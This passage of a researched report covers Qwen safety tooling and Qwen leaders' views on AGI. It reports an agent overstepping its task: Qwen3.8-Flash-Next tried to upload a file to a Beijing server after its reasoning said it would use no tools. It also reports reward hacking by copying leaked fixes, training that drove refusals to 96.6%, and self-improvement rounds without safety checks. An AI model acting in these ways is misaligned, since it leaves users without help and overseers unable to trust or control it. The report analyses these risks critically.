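These averages overstate Qwen3Guard's performance, because the team used the higher of the strict and loose policy scores for each test set, while an operator has to choose one policy. On English questions, the 8B model averages about 86 under either policy, slightly below the older PolyGuard's 87.0. It still leads on English answers under both policies.

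Qwen3Guard's large lead in Chinese comes partly from the team's own test of politically sensitive topics, which counts toward the averages. No older guardrail scored above 49 on that test. Without it, the lead on Chinese questions shrinks from almost 17 points to about 5. The older guardrails had not learned Alibaba's political policy, so their low scores on the test are a poor measure of their general quality.

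The 8B model scores two to three points lower when it judges an answer before it is finished. The gap can be much larger for the smallest model, whose streaming version (0.6B) scored 64.4 on multilingual questions, compared with 74.8 for the generative version. In about 86% of cases in a separate timing test, the streaming guard's first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. Harm within visible reasoning was harder to locate, and the guard caught it within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

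### Using the guard to train or steer another model

The team also used the guard to make Qwen3-4B safer. In one reinforcement learning experiment, the generative guard gave the model a reward of 1 if both its reasoning and its answer were safe, and 0 otherwise. The model learned to refuse almost everything, and its refusal rate with visible reasoning turned off rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

The team then added a second model that scored helpfulness. An unsafe answer could now earn at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, while any other answer kept its helpfulness score. This worked much better:

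| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The team sensibly graded the model with two outside judges instead of the guard used to train it. The judges' scores for the final model still differ by almost 12 points, so the size of the remaining risk depends on which one is right. The training also lowered the model's score with reasoning on from 55.9 to 51.2 on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The team nonetheless concludes that the model kept its general ability.

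The other experiment did not change the model's weights. The streaming guard checked the answer as the model generated it. When the guard flagged a problem, the system deleted the latest stretch of text, prompted the model to reconsider, and let it try again up to five times. The share of answers that WildGuard rated safe rose from 64.7% to 95.7% with reasoning off and from 59.0% to 88.9% with reasoning on. Users waited for an extra 70 to 101 tokens on average. Retraining gave better results, but this method is useful to an operator who can't retrain the model.

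### Outside tests and the limits of reading text

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the Saudi oil company Aramco tested 18 guardrail models on English and Chinese material (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *TRACE*). They collected four models' reasoning and answers to 1,993 questions, some disguised by one of ten attack methods. The 8B Qwen3Guard came second on questions (88.4) and third on final answers (83.6), but only seventh on reasoning (75.7), where the best guard scored 84.3. That is weaker than its result on the Qwen team's own test of reasoning, where it beat every older guard. Three language models, one of them a Qwen model, supplied most of the labels in *TRACE*, so small differences between guards mean little, but the gap on reasoning is too large to dismiss for that reason.

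Reasoning matters because a model can write out dangerous instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Wu and colleagues show Qwen3-8B doing this when asked about evading a drug test. They also tested a version of Qwen3-8B that someone had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Anyone can modify an open model this way or run it without a guard.

Alibaba's AAIG team (2026) describes another design in *PGuard*. The team points out that a separate guard takes extra computation and has no access to the internal state of the model it protects. PGuard reads that state directly and adds at most about 2.3% to the running time of a 122B Qwen3.5 model. Its average F1 on text questions is 0.836, which the team describes as approaching Qwen3Guard's, and it also handles images.

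The Qwen team says that clever rewording may get past Qwen3Guard, that the guard may flag some groups' language unfairly, and that it takes no account of local law. Qwen3Guard classifies text, but an agent can do damage through its actions. For example, none of the guard's categories covers an agent uploading a file without being asked.

### The upload attempt that Cohere reported

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, described such a case on 26 October 2026. It was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Alibaba had released in August, through a Microsoft test for security agents. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to The Next Web's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings, and tried to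 upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. Just before, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, so no data left it.

The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. But a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 such attempts, and the model has more than three million downloads on Hugging Face (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

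Cohere then looked for the cause by giving the model the beginning of its own command hundreds of times and letting it complete the rest. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model tried to access an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere had supplied the start of the command, so these percentages are much less alarming than they look. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that critics made this objection at the time. The objection doesn't apply to the original upload attempt, which the model made without such help.

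The behaviour seems most likely to be an unintended result of training. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to the company's own cloud, a model could learn to do the same. Several researchers proposed this explanation within days. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate and published its raw records for others to check. Сизов describes one early sceptic who read the records and accepted that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no sign of a backdoor or deliberate concealment.

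AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere sells models to governments and companies that might otherwise use Qwen for free, so Cohere had a commercial reason to publicise the case. But its practical warning holds whatever the cause. Running the model on an organisation's own servers keeps data from leaving only if the organisation also restricts the model's network access. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* argues against the common belief that using its own servers is enough. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, and Cornelißen reports that it did not answer questions from VentureBeat and The Register.

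### What Alibaba discloses about its flagships

Three weeks later, Alibaba made safety part of the launch of Qwen4-Max, a closed-weight model. Stan reports that the company kept training data for defensive computer security, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attacking skills. It also added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

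Filtering the data is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is limited in computer security because attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw. It would matter most for open models, such as the smaller Qwen4 models Alibaba has promised to open, because users can remove a trained refusal more easily than they can add missing knowledge. None of these measures addresses the kind of unrequested action that Cohere reported.

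Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results for particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found public safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The results were available by launch day for just nine models. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

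The count covers only what companies publish, and they may have run tests that they kept private. It also combines all nine companies, so it doesn't show whether Alibaba is better or worse than the rest. A company that releases many sizes of each model, as Alibaba does, could lower the percentage even if it tested the main model of each generation. Still, someone choosing an open model can rely only on published results, and most of these models had none.

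Alibaba does publish general rules in *Model Governance*, which lists six principles: people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. The rules ban using Qwen for child abuse material, surveillance without consent, terrorism, fraud and human trafficking, among other things. For high-risk decisions, such as medical, legal or financial ones, they require a qualified person to review the model's output before anyone acts on it. The specific bans don't mention chemical or biological weapons, although the general ban on causing harm would cover them.

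Alibaba uses automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to enforce the rules, and it can suspend an account after serious violations. This can work for customers of its paid services, but someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine has no account to suspend.

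## What have Qwen's leaders said about AGI and its dangers?

Nine months before Cohere reported the upload attempt, Lin Junyang said he worried more about models doing the wrong thing than saying it. This is probably the most specific public warning from a Qwen leader. Liu Dayiheng and Eddie Wu have talked mainly about how to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI well beyond human ability. ASI is usually expected to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks.

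### Lin Junyang on models that act by themselves

Lin was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, two months before he left Alibaba. There are two shortened English translations of the discussion. Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* includes his remarks on safety, while ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* omits them but includes more of what he said about computing power.

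Lin expected the next advance to come from models that keep learning as they work. A user would give an agent a loosely defined task, and the agent would decide how to do it and improve during a long job. He also wanted models to take more initiative. People have to prompt them now, but in future their surroundings might prompt them instead, and the models would decide for themselves what to do.

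Lin thought this created a bigger risk than harmful text, and gave the example of a model throwing a bomb into a conference hall. When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, somebody has to read it and act on it, and a filter can block it first. If an event triggers an agent, there may be nobody who asked for the action or sees it before it takes effect, so much more depends on the agent's judgement. Lin compared training such a model to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities.

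The argument is sound, but in the condensed translation Lin doesn't explain how to teach a model those values. He also doesn't mention outside limits, such as restricting an agent's network access, which stopped the upload in Cohere's test. He did not treat the danger as a reason to hold back, since he called this kind of self-directed learning a critical next step.

When the moderator also asked about automated AI researchers, Lin said they might not need much ability to learn on their own, because training a model could become a standard procedure. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) has a stronger version, in which he predicted that "AI training AI" would become a reality and stressed the need for safety education. That wording comes from a machine-written summary, so the translated discussion is better evidence of what he said.

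Lin's idea of AGI was modest. He said its appeal was in solving rare problems, where someone has searched everywhere and found no help. He described technical progress as steady, even if the public sees sudden leaps. He expected the most exciting work of the next three to five years to combine agents with robots, for example to run laboratory experiments.

### China's odds and the shortage of computing power

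Asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20%, which he called "already very optimistic." Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was quite high.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much of it as China. OpenAI and others were putting a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used the vast majority of its computing power just to deliver what it had already promised. Qwen staff made much the same complaint to management in March.

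Lin thought scarcity had one advantage, in that it forces a team to design its algorithms and computer systems to work well together. He also recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers, who needed three years to produce a chip, asked him whether models would still use the Transformer design and combine text with images by then. Lin wouldn't commit himself, and said he didn't even know if he would still be at Alibaba. Models did continue to do both, and he regretted not having pushed the chip team harder.

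### Lin's essay on "agentic thinking"

On 26 March 2026, about three weeks after resigning, Lin posted a long essay on X about where AI was going. It starts with the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic, where a computer can check the answer. This worked so well that much of the field concentrated on getting models to think for longer.

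Lin argues that longer reasoning is not always better, and that a model that reasons at length about everything may be failing to set priorities or to act. He expects "agentic thinking" to replace much of this lengthy reasoning, and defines it as "thinking in order to act, while interacting with an environment". An agent has to decide when to stop thinking and which tool to use first, work with incomplete information, change its plan after a failure, and keep track of a task over many steps.

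Lin writes of the attempt to combine two modes in Qwen3, "We did not get everything right." The difficulty was in the training data. Business customers with large volumes of routine work want short, cheap, predictable answers, while hard problems need long exploration. Without careful selection, the combined data made the model mediocre at both. The team therefore released separate versions for the two modes later in 2025. Lin still thinks a combined model is the right goal if it can adjust its effort to each question.

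Training agents also requires different infrastructure. When a coding agent has to run its program to see whether it works, the machines generating its attempts wait for the test results, and the machines doing the training wait for finished attempts. Lin therefore wants generation and training kept more separate. He also thinks developers should care about the quality of practice environments as much as they once cared about the variety of training data. Results that the Qwen team published two months later fit this view. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*, Qwen3.7-Max climbed the rankings on eight benchmarks as the number of training environments grew. The results were the team's own, however, and it had written some of the tests.

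The most important passage on safety is about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Lin calls it the hardest challenge in training agents, and says it becomes much more dangerous once a model has useful tools. A model with a search engine can look up the answers. If a coding agent is asked to fix an old bug and the project's history still contains a programmer's later repair, the agent can copy it and pass every test. Training then reinforces looking for leaked answers, while the developers believe the agent has become better at fixing bugs. Lin warns that such a training environment can make a model "look superhuman while actually training it to cheat".

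Lin expects the next serious research bottlenecks to include designing environments, building graders that are hard to fool, and preventing cheating. He also wants better interfaces between a model and the world it acts on. These proposals are more concrete than his January remark about values, but he presents them mainly as ways to get useful agents. The essay doesn't discuss catastrophic risk or loss of human control. Lin also doesn't connect cheating to his earlier worry, though an agent that has learned to exploit its tests might also take harmful shortcuts in real work.

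### Zhou Jingren on the pace of releases

Much less is on record about Zhou's views. According to 正见TrueView, he said in an interview during the September 2025 Apsara conference that rapid releases suited a global AI race in which companies were constantly chasing one another. At the Shanghai conference on 10 September 2026, he joined a panel with Han Xinyi, chief executive of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group. They discussed systems of agents and how an AI can get enough context to understand an individual.

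The first remark suggests that in 2025 Zhou saw speed as a normal response to competition. Neither remark is about AGI or catastrophic risk, and two remarks are too few to show what he thinks about either.

### Liu Dayiheng on larger models and self-improvement

In his talk at the Apsara conference on 22 September 2026, Liu said that increasing the number of parameters was still one of the core paths to ASI, according to 字母榜. Qwen4-Max stayed close to Qwen3.8-Max's size, but later versions, such as Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, are to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. That is roughly two to four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max has, according to Dunya News' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026).

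His other main theme was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better versions of itself. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) closely follows Alibaba's account of an experiment with Qwen3.8-Max. Normally, researchers find a weakness through tests or user feedback, prepare data to correct it, train the model once and release it, then begin the next round with human analysis again. In the experiment, Qwen3.8-Max itself set up the training process, made the training data, designed experiments and located faults. It ran for more than a month and completed 33 effective rounds. Alibaba put human involvement at "zero", while 字母榜 wrote that it was almost zero.

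The length is easy to confuse, because Alibaba has described several other projects in which the same model worked alone.

| What Qwen3.8-Max did | Time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Improved its own training | More than a month | 33 effective rounds |
| Built a software project from scratch | 16 days | 265 saved changes to the code |
| Designed the physical layout of a chip module | More than 60 hours | 42% less area, 59.5% less power |
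| Adapted the software that runs a newer Qwen model to an unfamiliar chip | Not given | 96% more output per running copy |

Alibaba described the 16-day project in August as an agent framework that could develop itself. This project is the easiest to check because the code is apparently public. Blanco (2026), in *Qwen de Alibaba se entrenó solo 33 veces sin humanos*, identifies it as a command-line tool called oh-my-cli and reports that no person reviewed or approved the changes. Blanco also describes a test in which the model wrote about 7,600 lines of code to repeat a published AI experiment, reproduced its main finding and improved on it with an idea of its own.

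The training experiment is harder to assess. Qwen3.8-Max's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45. (The model had scored 58 in August, so the testers had probably changed the index in between.) Artificial Analysis is independent of Alibaba, so the improvement is credible, but its cause is less clear. Alibaba credits self-improvement, post-training and other techniques. It had post-trained the improved version, a snapshot dated 2 September, for coding and office work, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). Nobody has published how many of the five points came from the 33 rounds, or what human researchers could have achieved with the same computing power.

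The published numbers also don't show that the process was speeding up. Alibaba would have to show that the improved model was better at making the next improvement, which would require scores for each round and a count of failed rounds. It has described a model doing a long stretch of research on its own training, which is still a substantial achievement and goes further than Lin's cautious remarks in January.

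Liu said that self-improvement had only begun to enter model training, the running of finished models and the joint design of models and chips. 字母榜 takes this to mean that the process is not yet mature or fully automatic. Neither 字母榜 nor IT168 reports that he said anything about the dangers of self-improvement.

### Eddie Wu's goal of superintelligence

Wu set this direction before Liu's appointment. At the 2025 Apsara conference he said that AGI was only the start and that AI would become a superintelligence able to improve itself, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). A year later he said the technical route to superintelligence was becoming clearer. 李 reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026) that Wu sees recursive self-improvement as the specific way to get there. Alibaba's announcement at the conference called greater intelligence and faster self-improvement Qwen's most important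 goal. Wu is chief executive and has also run the division that houses the team since June, so his ambition applies directly to the team's work.

Wu estimates that machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as people, and expects them eventually to do more than 1,000 times as much, which would be a more than 30,000-fold increase in that ratio. It is unclear how anyone would measure this, and the forecast also gives customers a reason to buy what Alibaba sells. Wu thinks the products that will define the new era don't exist yet. He compared today's coding assistants to the electric light of 1882, which replaced oil lamps before anyone had invented the washing machine or the air conditioner.

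The danger Wu described was a shortage of supplies for data centres, which he said was limiting how fast Alibaba Cloud could add computing power, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026). He wants Alibaba Cloud to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Wu also said that AI should align with human culture, taste and values, but he was arguing for models that understand sound, images and expressions. His aim was to make AI easier to deal with, whereas Lin had brought up values as a protection against harmful actions.

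### How the four compare

| | Expects | Fears | Proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Agents that learn and act on their own | Harmful actions, and cheating in training | Teaching values; better environments and graders |
| Zhou | A continuing race with fast releases | Little on record | Long-term research at a new institute |
| Liu | Larger models and more self-improvement, leading towards ASI | No danger mentioned in reports of his Apsara talk | Models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters |
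| Wu | Machines doing almost all thinking | Too little computing power | More chips and data centres |

Lin and his successors agree on more than the table suggests. Lin also believed in larger models, and Liu called his talk "Qwen: Towards Real-World Agents". They differ most in how much attention they give to training that goes wrong. Wu describes self-improvement as a process in which the model finds its own weaknesses, makes its own data and evaluates the results. If its grading is faulty, it can repeat the mistake round after round with nobody watching, a more serious form of the reward hacking Lin described. A higher score on an outside test is some evidence that this didn't happen in the 33 rounds, but the test measures ability and wouldn't show whether the model had also learned unwanted behavior. IT168's detailed account of the experiment mentions no safety checks between rounds.
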